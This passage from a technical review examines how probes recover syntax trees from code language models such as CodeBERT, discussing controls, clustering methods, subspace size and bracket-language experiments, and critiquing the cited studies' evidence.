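All the models scored highest in their middle layers, as BERT does on English. Ma and colleagues' subtree test worked best in shallow layers, but the syntactic role of a single token was easier to detect in deep ones. AST-Probe has to predict the grouping and the labels from the same layer, and its score drops if either is wrong. The peak in the middle could therefore be a compromise between two kinds of information that are strongest at opposite ends of the model. Separate scores for d, c and u at each layer would show whether this is right.

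### Does the subspace have 64 to 128 dimensions?

To estimate the size of the syntactic subspace, Hernández López and colleagues varied the number of dimensions that V keeps. F1 was highest at 64 to 128 dimensions and fell as the number approached the full 768. They conclude that the models store syntax in a small part of their hidden-state space.

But the fall near 768 comes from the orthogonality constraint, as they acknowledge. If V keeps all 768 dimensions, it can only rotate the space, and rotation doesn't change distances:

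```
‖Vᵀ(hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ)‖²  =  ‖hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ‖²
```

The predicted heights are then the squared distances between the raw hidden states, whatever V is. Training can still adjust the labels but not the positions of the cuts.

The same problem arises gradually at smaller sizes. Suppose the steps across two gaps have one coordinate that reflects the tokens' names and one that reflects syntax:

```
             name   syntax     syntax only    both coordinates

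outer gap      1      3             9          1 + 9  = 10
inner gap      5      1             1         25 + 1  = 26
```

The outer gap should have the larger value. It does if V keeps only the syntax coordinate, but not if V keeps both, because the names then outweigh the syntax. A structural probe could keep both coordinates and shrink the one for names. AST-Probe must either keep a direction at full strength or discard it, so it may have to discard directions that contain some syntactic information along with much else.

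Experiments on English support this explanation. Hewitt and Manning placed no such constraint on B, and their scores levelled off beyond 64 or 128 dimensions without falling. Any matrix B amounts to a rotation, a stretch along each axis and a second rotation, and the second rotation does not affect distances. In *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) therefore trained a probe with one rotation and one list of stretching factors. On BERT-large, using the full 1,024 dimensions, its distance correlation was 0.842, against 0.843 for the ordinary structural probe. So rotating the full space does no harm as long as the probe can also stretch it, which AST-Probe cannot do.

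Their method also gives its own estimate of the subspace's size, because many of the stretching factors shrink to zero during training. An extra penalty on the factors pushes more of them to zero. These are the results for distances in English dependency trees:

| Penalty on the factors | Dimensions left | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 189 | 0.842 |
| 0.005 | 76 | 0.835 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 0.784 |
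| 0.1 | 14 | 0.746 |

In this table, syntax is lost gradually as the number of dimensions falls. Going from 189 dimensions to 76 barely lowers the correlation, and 14 still give a fairly high one. The right number depends on how much accuracy one is prepared to lose and on what the probe has to predict. For the depth of each word in the tree, a single dimension was enough for a correlation of 0.822.

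Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, made the tolerance part of the definition by looking for the smallest number of dimensions from which a small neural network could come within 0.05 of its best accuracy. To find the head of each English word from BERT's hidden states, the network needed between 13 and 20 dimensions, depending on the layer, in layers after the first. It needs fewer dimensions than a linear probe, perhaps because it can use information arranged in more complicated ways.

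So this probe works best with 64 to 128 dimensions. A small part of the hidden state is still enough to recover much of the tree, which is consistent with the English results. But the range doesn't show how many dimensions CodeBERT uses to represent syntax, and a probe that could stretch the space might do better with more dimensions or equally well with fewer.

### Does an F1 of 0.75 prove that it exists?

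Hernández López and colleagues write that they "prove the existence of a syntactic subspace" containing the syntactic information of the programming language. But training will find some 128-dimensional subspace that works better than others for any model, even the CodeBERT with random weights, where the best one gave an F1 of about 0.37. The claim therefore depends on how much of the tree the subspace contains, and they did not say in advance what score would show that such a subspace exists.

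At an F1 of 0.75, roughly a quarter of the constructs are wrong or missing. The complete version of the paper's example program has 12 constructs. If the probe had a 75% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it would recover the whole tree about 3% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because one wrong cut tends to spoil several constructs, which concentrates the errors in fewer programs. But an average F1 of 0.75 is compatible with very few completely correct trees. AST-Probe can output a whole labelled tree for any program, which earlier probes could not, but that tree often contains errors.

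The encoding allows better results. Shen and colleagues reached an F1 of 91.8 (on a scale of 0 to 100) on the Penn Treebank with the same kind of lists, using a full neural parser trained for the task. The gap is even larger for code, because an ordinary parser recovers every tree perfectly. Either CodeBERT's hidden states lack some of the information, or they contain it but a projection that cannot stretch the space fails to recover it. The score of 0.75 is a lower bound on what can be decoded, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

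There is good evidence that a probe with around 100,000 parameters can recover most of the labelled structure of short programs from 128 dimensions of a trained model, but not from an untrained one. This doesn't show that the model uses that structure. In Agarwal and colleagues' study of English, syntax probes failed to predict how well models handled even subject-verb agreement, where one would most expect a syntax tree to be useful.

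### Later uses of the encoding

In *DeepCodeProbe*, Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024) adapted AST-Probe to much smaller models, built for tasks such as finding duplicated code or writing comments. They considered the lists from binary trees unsuitable because a probe might have to predict more than 4,000 values from an input of only 128. AST-Probe avoids this mismatch because it has a hidden state for every token, and each prediction draws on one or two of them. DeepCodeProbe reuses the names d, c and u with different meanings. Here, d and c record the positions of nodes and their children in the original tree, and u holds a vector for each node. They conclude that these models capture abstract patterns that help with their tasks but learn only a limited part of the language's syntax. Larger versions did somewhat better but trained more slowly and overfitted.

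CoHalLo, published in December 2025, uses AST-Probe's encoding to find the faulty lines in AI-generated code that runs but does not do what the user asked, which Jia and colleagues call hallucinated code. They had six language models each write five answers to each of 500 programming problems. Annotators checked the resulting 15,000 programs and marked the faulty lines in 6,683 of them.

CoHalLo works in three steps. First, Jia and colleagues fine-tune a code model such as GraphCodeBERT to classify whole programs as faulty or sound. A probe then rebuilds a syntax tree from the classifier's hidden states. Finally, CoHalLo compares this tree with the parser's tree and gives each line a score, and the lines with the highest scores are the suspects. With GraphCodeBERT, the classifier had an F1 of 0.86, and the ranking of lines gave these results:

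| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Top-ranked line is faulty | 42.5% of programs |
| A faulty line is among the top 3 | 61.5% |
| A faulty line is among the top 5 | 73.6% |
| A faulty line is among the top 10 | 83.3% |
| Faulty lines found by reading 1% of the code | 5.3% |
| Code to read to find 20% of the faulty lines | 15.5% |

The last two rows are easier to judge than the others because we can compare them with random order. Reading 1% of the code at random would find about 1% of the faulty lines, so the very top of CoHalLo's ranking is useful. But finding 20% of the faulty lines at random would take about 20% of the code, and CoHalLo reduces that only to 15.5%.

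The percentages in the first four rows have no such comparison. Jia and colleagues say that CoHalLo outperforms several baselines, but they don't report the baselines' scores. Their figures are consistent with a test set of 174 programs and 588 faulty lines. That is more than three faulty lines per program, so it is fairly easy to get at least one into the top ten. In a test set of that size, the gap between GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 (37.9%), the weakest of the four models they tried, is eight programs.

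It is also unclear why the method should work. Jia and colleagues describe it as finding discrepancies between the two trees, but their algorithm awards points for matches. Each construct that appears in both trees adds one point to each of its tokens, or 1.5 points if it is a control structure such as a loop. A line's score is the sum of its tokens' points. They reason that fine-tuning strengthens the features relevant to faults and suppresses the rest, so any structure the probe can still recover must be related to the faults.

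If the probe recovers the tree of the four-token example perfectly, the line `selected = element` scores 9 points, because each of its three tokens belongs to three constructs. The line with `break` scores 2, because its only token belongs to two. The longer line ranks first whether or not it contains a fault. Long lines may well contain more faults, and ranking the lines by length alone would show how much of CoHalLo's success comes from line length.

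It is also unclear how fine-tuning affects the rebuilt tree. Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Code*, compared what probes could recover from a code model before and after fine-tuning on five tasks. The most information was lost on code classification tasks, and they suggest that models fine-tuned for these tasks may rely on spurious features instead of syntax or meaning. Jia and colleagues' model is also a fine-tuned classifier. A construct could be missing from its rebuilt tree because fine-tuning erased it, because CodeBERT or its relatives never encoded it, or because the probe made an error, as it did on a quarter of the constructs before any fine-tuning. Jia and colleagues do not report how accurate their rebuilt trees are, so readers cannot tell which of these causes is responsible.

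## Controls and rival probes

A model's training is only one source of a probe's score. Tokens alone carry some information about the tree, untrained layers still mix context, a flexible probe can memorise its answers, and trees in the same language tend to have similar shapes. Controls measure the score that each of these other sources can produce on its own.

| Control | What it uses | What a high score would mean |
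|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | Vectors from before the first layer | Tokens and their positions are enough |
| Random-weight baseline | Hidden states from untrained layers | Mixing context is enough, without learning |
| Control task | The model's real hidden states, with arbitrary labels | The probe can memorise |
| Position-only tree | No hidden states | The usual shape of the trees is enough |
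| Renamed identifiers | Code with meaningless names | The probe does not need the names |
| Stripped layout | Code without optional spaces and line breaks | The probe does not need the layout |

Studies of code models have used these controls unevenly, and none of the experiments below stripped the layout.

| Experiment | Embedding layer | Random weights | Control task | Position only | Renamed code |
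|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, distance probe | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Wan and colleagues, trees without a trained probe | Yes | No | Not applicable | Yes | No |
| AST-Probe | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anand and colleagues, clusters | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ma and colleagues, node pairs and token roles | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Yin et al., node types | No | No | No | No | No |

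### What untrained networks can do

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The standard analysis of the time tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, reports similar artefacts in neural networks. They fed 300 sentences from film reviews to an untrained BERT with random weights, and a simple probe on its layers could partly tell positive sentences from negative ones. Random layers scramble word vectors without erasing them, so a probe can still pick up on words like "terrible".

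Correcting for the number of tests filters out effects that chance could explain, but not effects that are large compared with chance and no larger than those in a randomised network. To catch those, researchers have to run the same analysis on the randomised network. When Méloux and colleagues did this for probing, some findings disappeared and the remaining effects shrank substantially.

In Hewitt and Manning's experiment on English, even a probe on an untrained layer recovered almost 60% of the edges. Among the code experiments above, only AST-Probe has this kind of baseline, and its score on CodeBERT was about twice its baseline score. Training may have had an equally large effect in the other studies, but their results don't show whether it did.

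Méloux and colleagues also list other comparisons, such as resetting one block of the network at a time or using partly trained checkpoints. RoBERTa, which learned from English and supplied CodeBERT's starting weights, in effect served as such a checkpoint for AST-Probe. Another suggestion, rotating the hidden states at random, would reveal nothing about a structural probe. If Q is the rotation, the probe can undo it by using BQᵀ in place of B:

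```
‖BQᵀ(Qhᵢ − Qhⱼ)‖²  =  ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²
```

### Arbitrary labels

A random-weight baseline changes the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead kept the model and changed the task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "chef" might always count as a verb. For dependency trees, they randomly assigned each word to always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe can learn these tasks only by recognising each word and memorising its assignment.

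They call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity. These are their results on the first layer of ELMo, where a bilinear probe scores each pair of words with a single matrix:

| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | Neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
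| Heads of words | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads of words | Neural network | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The neural network found more heads than the bilinear probe, but its lead was even larger when the heads were arbitrary. Its advantage may therefore come from its own capacity rather than from ELMo. Shrinking the part-of-speech network from 1,000 hidden units to 10 cut its accuracy on the control task to 80.6% and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off parts of its input during training, did little to restrain the neural networks.

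Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe found parts of speech slightly more accurately in ELMo's first layer than in its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher in the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. It could also be easier to read from the early layers of code models, where several probes do best.

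*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, although the word can be a noun or a verb. It also objects that the resulting task may be fairly trivial and unlike natural language. The best strategy is pure memorisation, so the control measures little besides memorisation.

Memorisation would be even easier in code, because most Java tokens are keywords, operators or punctuation, and Java has only about a hundred of these symbols. A probe that memorised one label for each symbol would get most tokens right. One remedy is to report the control score separately for names. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses another. Its training and test sets share no word types (or no word pairs or triples, depending on the task), so memorised labels don't help at test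 time. This works for variable names but not for keywords, because all Java programs draw on the same small set of them.

Hewitt and Liang designed their tasks for labels and heads, but the idea carries over to distances. A tester could give each token type v a random depth c(v) and train the structural probe on

```
control distance(i, j)  =  c(type of token i) + c(type of token j)
```

Like distances predicted from depth alone, these control distances describe a star, in which every node connects directly to the centre and no nodes are grouped together. If a probe fitted them as well as it fits the real distances, its high correlation on real code would be weak evidence that it had recovered syntax.

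### Trees from shape alone

A tree builder that ignores the code can outperform one that uses a model's token embeddings. In the tree-building experiment by Wan and colleagues, right-branching trees, which always cut off the first remaining token, reached an F1 of 26.4 in Python, compared with 16.9 for random cuts and 19.1 for CodeBERT's embedding layer.

The right-branching rule suits expressions such as `not x`, where an operator comes before the thing it applies to. But over a whole function, all its groups run to the last token, and very few real constructs do. For a block of 20 assignments like `x = a + b`, a right-branching tree has 99 groups and the true tree has 41 with more than one token. Only three match: the block, the last assignment and the last sum. A score that required exact spans would be

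```
F1 = 2 · 3 / (99 + 41)  ≈  4%
```

Much of the 26.4 probably comes from the scoring method, which identifies a construct by only two of its tokens. The models' own trees benefit from the same leniency, which makes the baseline even more necessary.

The comparison looks different for different constructs. This table gives the best of the four shape-only rules (random, balanced, left-branching and right-branching) for each construct, next to the models' trees:

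| Construct | Best shape-only tree (%) | CodeBERT (%) | GraphCodeBERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 44.1 | 41.0 | 96.0 |
| Attribute | 43.3 | 66.7 | 75.5 |
| Argument | 51.0 | 88.4 | 67.8 |
| List | 34.2 | 56.9 | 80.9 |
| Assignment | 14.3 | 70.5 | 72.9 |
| Statement | 22.7 | 66.1 | 64.0 |

CodeBERT scores 41.0% on parameters, slightly below a fixed rule. Without that control, the score would look like a modest success. Its result on assignments is far more convincing because no rule scores above 14.3% there.

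The models had an advantage over the rules because Wan and colleagues report the best result across layers, attention heads and ways of measuring difference. Attention alone gives 312 combinations (12 layers, 12 heads plus their average, and two measures). Picking the best of so many raises the score somewhat unless the choice is made on separate data, but this is unlikely to account for a lead of 19 to 25 points.

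### Names and layout

Renaming the identifiers in a program tests whether a probe relies on words like `file` or `index`. Yin et al. have a good method for this. They replaced every user-defined name with a random string of two to seven characters, reran the program's unit tests, and kept only the functions that passed. They then compared the model's hidden states before and after renaming. The states were most similar in layers 8 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and layers 31 to 43 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which suggests that names matter least there. They had both a syntax probe and the renamed code, but did not run the probe on that code.

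A tokenizer usually splits random strings into more pieces than ordinary names. Averaging those pieces changes the distances a probe predicts, so replacing names with random strings could lower the probe's score even if it never relied on the names. Swapping in real names with the same number of pieces as the originals would avoid this.

Ma and colleagues ran all their code through automatic formatters, mainly to make it easier to align the tokens with the tree. Formatted code indents each nested block by a fixed amount, so a probe can read much of the nesting from the white space if the model's tokens include it. Putting each Java function on a single line would test whether the probe relies on indentation. Layout is easy to remove in Java or C because the tree doesn't depend on line breaks, but Python doesn't allow the same test because its indentation is part of the grammar.

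### DirectProbe, a probe without a classifier

Anand and colleagues used a clustering method instead of a trained probe, because a trained probe can learn the task itself. Zhou and Srikumar introduced the method in *DirectProbe* (2021). It starts with each labelled example as its own cluster, then merges clusters with the same label unless the merged cluster would overlap a cluster with another label. The region a cluster occupies is its convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all its points. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) explains that the finished clusters approximate the set of all boundaries a classifier could draw, while training a classifier produces just one.

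Anand and colleagues paired keywords in Python functions, such as `if` or `return`, with any other token or, in a separate test, only with names. They subtracted one token's hidden state from the other's and labelled the difference with the distance between the tokens in the syntax tree, from 2 to 6. They built clusters from 80% of the 1,300 pairs at each distance, then gave each new pair the label of the nearest cluster. Random guessing among the five distances would be right 20% of the time.

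For keywords paired with any token, GraphCodeBERT's last-layer accuracy averaged 0.71 and fell from 0.84 at distance 2 to 0.57 at distance 6. The larger models CodeGen (3.7 billion parameters) and CodeT5+ 2B averaged 0.57 and 0.56. Anand and colleagues conclude that the hidden states lack the information to tell common syntactic structures apart, and that larger models encode less of this information. Because the method usually needed more clusters than there were labels, they also conclude that models encode syntax non-linearly.

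The accuracy figures are hard to interpret without an embedding-layer control. An `if` and the colon that ends its condition are always two edges apart, so a cluster can get that pair right from the tokens alone. At distance 6 the tokens are usually less informative, so part of the fall in accuracy from 0.84 to 0.57 could come from the tokens themselves rather than from what the layers add.

DirectProbe does not train a probe, so the nearest cluster depends on every coordinate of the hidden state at its original scale, including coordinates that encode names or meanings. A structural probe can shrink those coordinates. On ordinary English text, raw distances did much worse than the trained probes of Diego-Simón and colleagues. A low DirectProbe score may therefore mean only that syntax is a small part of the hidden state.

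### Is the encoding non-linear?

Even a perfect structural probe can produce extra clusters, because it uses only the length of the difference between two representations, not its direction. After the probe's linear map, the differences at tree distance k lie on a shell of radius √k around the origin. The convex hull of the shell for distance 3 contains the shell for distance 2, so no flat boundary can separate the two. The cluster test would therefore count this geometry as non-linear.

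Reversed pairs also show, without any geometry of shells, that the convex hulls for different distances can overlap. The keywords `if` and `else` can be paired in either order, and the two resulting differences are exact opposites, so their midpoint is zero. If the sample contains such a reversed pair at each of two distances, the convex hulls for both distances include zero and must overlap. This can't happen when a keyword is paired with a name, because the keyword always comes first, which may be why those pairs needed fewer clusters.

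Anand and colleagues used a second task, predicting whether two tokens share a parent, and here they joined the two hidden states end to end instead of subtracting them. Take `if x:` and `if y:` in the same program. Each `if` shares a parent with its own variable and not with the other one, which gives two pairs with each label:

```
same parent:         [if₁ ; x]   and   [if₂ ; y]
different parents:   [if₁ ; y]   and   [if₂ ; x]
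```

Both rows have the same average, so the two convex hulls overlap regardless of what the model encodes. A sample that contains all four pairs therefore cannot have one cluster per label.

The cluster sizes weaken the conclusion further. GraphCodeBERT's nine clusters for tree distance were very uneven. For each distance, the largest cluster held all the training pairs at distance 4, 95% at distance 2, 91% at distance 5 and 89% at distance 6. Only distance 3 was substantially split. In a third task, on data flow, CodeBERT, UniXcoder, CodeT5 and PLBART each needed four clusters for three labels, but the fourth contained only one example.

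A low cluster count does not prove that an encoding is linear. The more dimensions a hidden state has, the easier it is to separate any two sets of points. With 1,040 training pairs per distance and at least 2,079 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate two distances even if the labels are random, provided the points are in general position (no special alignment). Among the eight models in the main comparison, the four largest were the ones that formed exactly five clusters for keywords and names in the last layer, and larger models usually have wider hidden states. But PLBART, with only 110 million parameters, also formed five in its last encoder layer, so width does not fully explain the low counts.

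Counting clusters cannot show whether a linear map is enough to recover syntax trees. A better test would be to compare a linear structural probe with a more flexible one on new programs, with control tasks for both.

### Last layers and larger models

Anand and colleagues draw their main conclusions from last layers, but their appendix includes results from earlier ones. Averaging over the five distances, for keywords paired with any token, gives:

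| Model | Earlier layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.76 (layer 5) | 0.71 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.76 (layer 5) | 0.71 |
| UniXcoder | 0.75 (layer 5) | 0.48 |
| CodeT5 | 0.74 (layer 9) | 0.71 |
| CodeT5+ 2B | 0.66 (layer 10) | 0.56 |
| CodeGen | 0.64 (layer 8) | 0.57 |

UniXcoder appears to fail in its last layer but to do about as well as the other models in layer 5. The last layer has to prepare the model's output, so it may well discard structure that earlier layers held. Wan and colleagues also found the highest correlations for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT in layer 5. In that layer, both models form exactly five clusters for keywords and names, which counts as linear by the study's own criterion.

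The decline with distance persists at an earlier layer, with GraphCodeBERT still falling from 0.88 to 0.63 at layer 5. Some decline is expected if distances follow the shell pattern, because the gap between √2 and √3 is 0.32 while the gap between √5 and √6 is only 0.21. The same amount of noise would then cause more errors at longer distances.

The larger models still trail by about 0.1 in their middle layers, but size is probably not the main reason. Among the eight models in the main comparison, the lowest last-layer average is 0.53, from a CodeT5+ model with 220 million parameters that was trained to match code with text. The ordinary CodeT5+ models with 220 million and 770 million parameters both average 0.65. The figures for CodeT5+ 2B appear to come from its encoder, which has the design of a 350-million-parameter model. Its larger decoder, measured separately, did even worse, but a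 decoder reads from left to right, which limits it regardless of size.

The evidence on fine-tuning is somewhat better. CodeT5 averages 0.71 in its last layer, and a version fine-tuned to summarise code averages 0.62. The two models share an architecture and a starting point, so the difference more plausibly comes from the fine-tuning.

### Node pairs and token roles

Ma and colleagues trained probes to predict two targets that are simpler than distances. They tested seven code models, including the decoder-only StarCoder and CodeLlama, on Java programs, and the smaller models also on C and C++. A small trained attention layer combines the tokens of each node into one vector, and a neural network then makes the prediction. They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses.

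The node-pair probe, which tests whether two nodes share a subtree, scored above 0.7 in many layers. It peaked in the early layers, perhaps because the task is easy to solve from position. Nodes in the same expression tend to be close together in the text, and negative pairs come from two different expressions, so a probe could classify many pairs correctly from token distance alone. A baseline using only text distance would have shown how many pairs can be classified this way.

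The second probe predicts a token's role, defined by the type of its parent node. There are 36 roles for Java and 33 for C and C++. The probe can identify the role of `while` from the token alone, but it needs context for a bracket, which belongs to a parenthesised expression after `if` and to an argument list after a method name. One of the Java roles is "ERROR", the label a parser gives to code it cannot parse, so some of the reference trees are guesses.

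Role scores generally rose with depth, and CodeT5 peaked around layer 10 of 12. StarCoder and CodeLlama did worse on roles than the smaller models, although their hidden states have 6,144 and 4,096 dimensions, compared with 768 in the smaller models. Ma and colleagues suggest that the larger models store so much other information that syntax is harder to observe, and they warn that a poor score does not mean the syntactic information is missing. Good scores may reflect memorisation by the probe, because Hewitt and Liang found that neural-network probes are the most able to memorise, and this study ran no control task.

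### Node types, layer by layer

Yin et al. used a linear classifier to predict the syntax-tree node for each token, with labels such as `FunctionDef` or `BinOp`. In both their models, accuracy was highest in the earliest layers and dipped further in. They interpret the layers around the dip as "concept layers", which represent what a program does more than how it is written. Programs that solve the same problem in different languages also had similar hidden states in these layers, which supports that interpretation.

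The high probe scores in early layers could come from token identity. A token like `for` nearly determines its node type, and the early layers have changed its vector little. The curve of scores across layers would then measure how easily a linear probe can recognise the token, while the encoding of syntax could stay constant or even improve. Running a control task at every layer would separate token recognition from syntax.

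*What, Where, and How* (2026) reports no such dip. Its linear probes distinguished prompts for 24 constructs with keywords, such as `try` and `while`, from matched control prompts with 97.6% to 99.7% accuracy at all 28 layers of a Qwen model. A keyword in the prompt makes the task very easy, and scores so close to 100% leave little room for a dip.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies place syntax at almost every depth of the network, but they also measure different things:

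| Target | Probe | Where it does best |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between all tokens (Wan and colleagues) | Linear map and squared length | Layer 5 of 12 |
| Distance from a keyword, 2 to 6 (Anand and colleagues) | Nearest cluster | Usually before the last layer |
| Same subtree or not (Ma and colleagues) | Neural network | Layers 2 to 5 |
| Role of a token (Ma and colleagues) | Neural network | Deeper layers |
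| Type of a token's node (Yin et al.) | Linear classifier | Earliest layers |

The results of Anand and colleagues are compatible with those of earlier probing studies, including the one by Wan and colleagues, although Anand and colleagues present them as contradictory. Predictions that are often slightly wrong can still correlate strongly with the true distances, whereas accuracy counts every near miss as an error. For example, if a probe predicts the exact distance 60% of the time and is otherwise off by one, equally often in either direction, its predictions correlate with the truth at about 0.9 on distances spread evenly from 2 to 6.

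Probes for token roles seem to improve with depth, while probes for node types do best in the earliest layers. A token's role comes from its parent node and often depends on context, whereas node type depends more on the token itself. The scoring may widen the gap, because plain accuracy gives most weight to the most common tokens, which in code are keywords and punctuation. Ma and colleagues also report an average that counts every role equally. The clearest rise with depth comes from bidirectional models, but Yin et al. tested only decoder-only models, in which a token's hidden state cannot reflect what follows it.

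Better controls would probably resolve most of these disagreements, but they would not show whether the models use the structure that the probes find. *What, Where, and How* tested this by removing the internal features specific to each construct. This lowered the probability of the expected token more than removing random features did, but only for `import`, `try`, `while` and `assert`. `break` failed the test, and rarer constructs showed no measurable effect, although linear probes had identified all of them almost perfectly.

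## Bracket languages: testing whether the model uses the tree

To test whether a model uses a structure, researchers have to change that structure inside the model and see what happens to the output. This is difficult with ordinary code, because names, idioms and grammar can all help predict the next token. Bracket languages are much simpler because the type of a closing bracket depends on exactly one earlier token. A few lines of code can find that token, so an experimenter knows what the model has to compute.

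### Depth, stack and distance

The Dyck language Dyck-(k, m) contains every correctly nested string with k types of bracket and at most m brackets open at once. For example, `([{}])` belongs to Dyck-(3, 3), while `([)]` belongs to no Dyck language because its pairs cross. In *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, Hayakawa and Sato (2024) explain that Dyck languages are interesting because Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that any context-free language can be made from one by keeping only the strings that fit a regular pattern and then replacing symbols.

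A program can check nesting with a stack. It puts each opening bracket on top of the stack and takes it off again when its partner arrives. The depth is the number of brackets on the stack after each token:

```
token            (    [    {    }    ]    )
depth            1    2    3    2    1    0
top of stack     (    [    {    [    (    –
```

The top of the stack determines which closing bracket can come next. After `([{}` it is `[`, so `]` is the only legal one.

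For tree distances, give each pair of brackets a node, with the two brackets and any pairs between them as its children:

```
bracket tree              distances    (   [   {   }   ]   )

( ) pair                  (            0   3   4   4   3   2
├─ (                      [            3   0   3   3   2   3
├─ [ ] pair               {            4   3   0   2   3   4
│  ├─ [                   }            4   3   2   0   3   4
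│  ├─ { } pair            ]            3   2   3   3   0   3
│  │  ├─ {                )            2   3   4   4   3   0
│  │  └─ }
│  └─ ]
└─ )
```

These distances follow from the depths. Let the level of a bracket be the number of pairs it lies in, counting its own, so `{` and `}` have level 3. If bracket i comes before bracket j, then:

```
distance(i, j)  =  level(i) + level(j) + 2
                   − 2 · (lowest depth from i up to the token before j)
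```

For `{` and `]`, the levels are 3 and 2 and the lowest depth is 2, which gives 3 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 3. Every value in the formula is available once bracket j arrives, and no later token can change it. Bracket strings therefore avoid the limit on distance probes when a decoder-only model reads code such as `a + b * c`. All the pairs around a bracket are already open when it appears, so its hidden state could record its whole path from the root.

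An exact language still leaves a choice of tree. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, defines strings with one bracket type by the first grammar below, while Hayakawa and Sato use the second, with one such rule for each type (ε is the empty string):

```
S → ε  |  ( S )  |  S S
X → ε  |  ( X ) X
```

The first grammar is ambiguous because it can group either the first two or the last two pairs of `()()()`. The second gives each string one tree but places each pair below the one before it. In `()[]`, `(` and `[` are therefore three edges apart, whereas they would be four apart in a tree with a common root for both pairs.

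### What the probes recover

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small models on 10,000 strings from Dyck-(20, 10) and then tested which of the three quantities the models use. Each model has two layers with one attention head each and hidden states of 16, 32 or 64 dimensions, and the largest has 135,424 parameters. The models' accuracy on closing brackets at least ten tokens after their partners was between 98.2% and 100%.

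The probes read the hidden states after the second layer. A linear regression predicts depth, a classifier predicts the type of bracket on top of the stack, and a structural probe with 32 rows predicts distance. For the matched outer brackets of `([{}])`, Sharma and colleagues give a distance of 2, as in the tree above. They also tested whether probes trained on strings of up to 64 tokens work on strings of 128 or more, and whether probes trained on depths up to 4 work on strings that reach a depth of 8 or more. One of the two scores in the table, R², is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

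| Test strings | Depth, correlation | Depth, R² | Distance, correlation | Distance, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training strings | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.35 | −0.17 |
| Longer | 0.18 | −2.20 | 0.18 | −1.98 |
| Deeper | 0.38 | −1.00 | 0.19 | −1.18 |

Sharma and colleagues describe depth and distance as strongly decodable, but this is hard to accept for distance, because the probe's predictions are further from the truth than a constant guess would be, even on familiar strings. The classifier for the top of the stack, however, was right every time on all three sets.

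Judging by the group sizes, Sharma and colleagues probably drew the longer and deeper strings from their 1,000 ordinary test strings. If so, neither the model nor the probes had seen these strings before, but only the model had trained on others of such length and depth. Its training strings ran up to 512 tokens. The model's accuracy on the longer and deeper strings stayed above 99%, so the drop in the table reflects how badly the probes generalise.

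Could the weak result for distance come from the loss? Like Dawes and colleagues' probe for binary trees, this one fits ordinary distance, which cannot exactly represent a node together with three neighbours. But the inner nodes of a bracket tree have no hidden states, so the probe only has to place the brackets themselves. For `([{}])` it can do this exactly in five dimensions:

```
(  =  (√7, 0,  1, 0, 0)     [  =  (0, 0, 0,  1, 0)     {  =  (0, √7, 0, 0,  1)
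)  =  (√7, 0, −1, 0, 0)     ]  =  (0, 0, 0, −1, 0)     }  =  (0, √7, 0, 0, −1)
```

For instance, the straight-line distance from `(` to `{` is √(7 + 7 + 1 + 1) = 4. But ordinary distance fails for some larger strings, such as a bracket pair that contains seven other pairs, each with one more pair inside.

The choice of loss would probably have little effect even if the hidden states were arranged to suit squared distance. The probe would then predict the square roots of the true distances, up to a scaling factor. If the distances from 2 to 6 were equally common, those predictions would still correlate with the true distances at 0.997 and reach an R² of 0.78. The choice of loss may have lowered the R² somewhat, but it can't by itself explain a correlation of 0.35.

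The choice of layer is a more likely cause. The last layer may no longer encode the tree distances, as seems to be the case in some of the code models Anand and colleagues tested. Probing the first layer of the bracket models would be an easy way to check this.

Depth has the opposite problem, because a probe may find it in a model that has learned nothing. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) gave bracket strings to Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, at 154 points in its training. Before any training, a linear probe on layer 2 already predicted depth with an R² of 0.864. Untrained attention mixes the vectors of earlier tokens, so its output probably retains a trace of how many brackets have opened and closed. By contrast, the R² for the number of tokens back to the latest unclosed bracket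 rose from 0.034 to 0.684 during training. Sharma and colleagues report no random-weight baseline, so some of their 0.67 for depth may not come from training.

### Removing the probe's directions

The first intervention deletes what the probe found. Take r perpendicular directions of length 1 from the probe and make them the columns of a matrix U. Subtracting a hidden state's components along those directions leaves the rest of it unchanged:

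```
h′  =  h − UUᵀh
```

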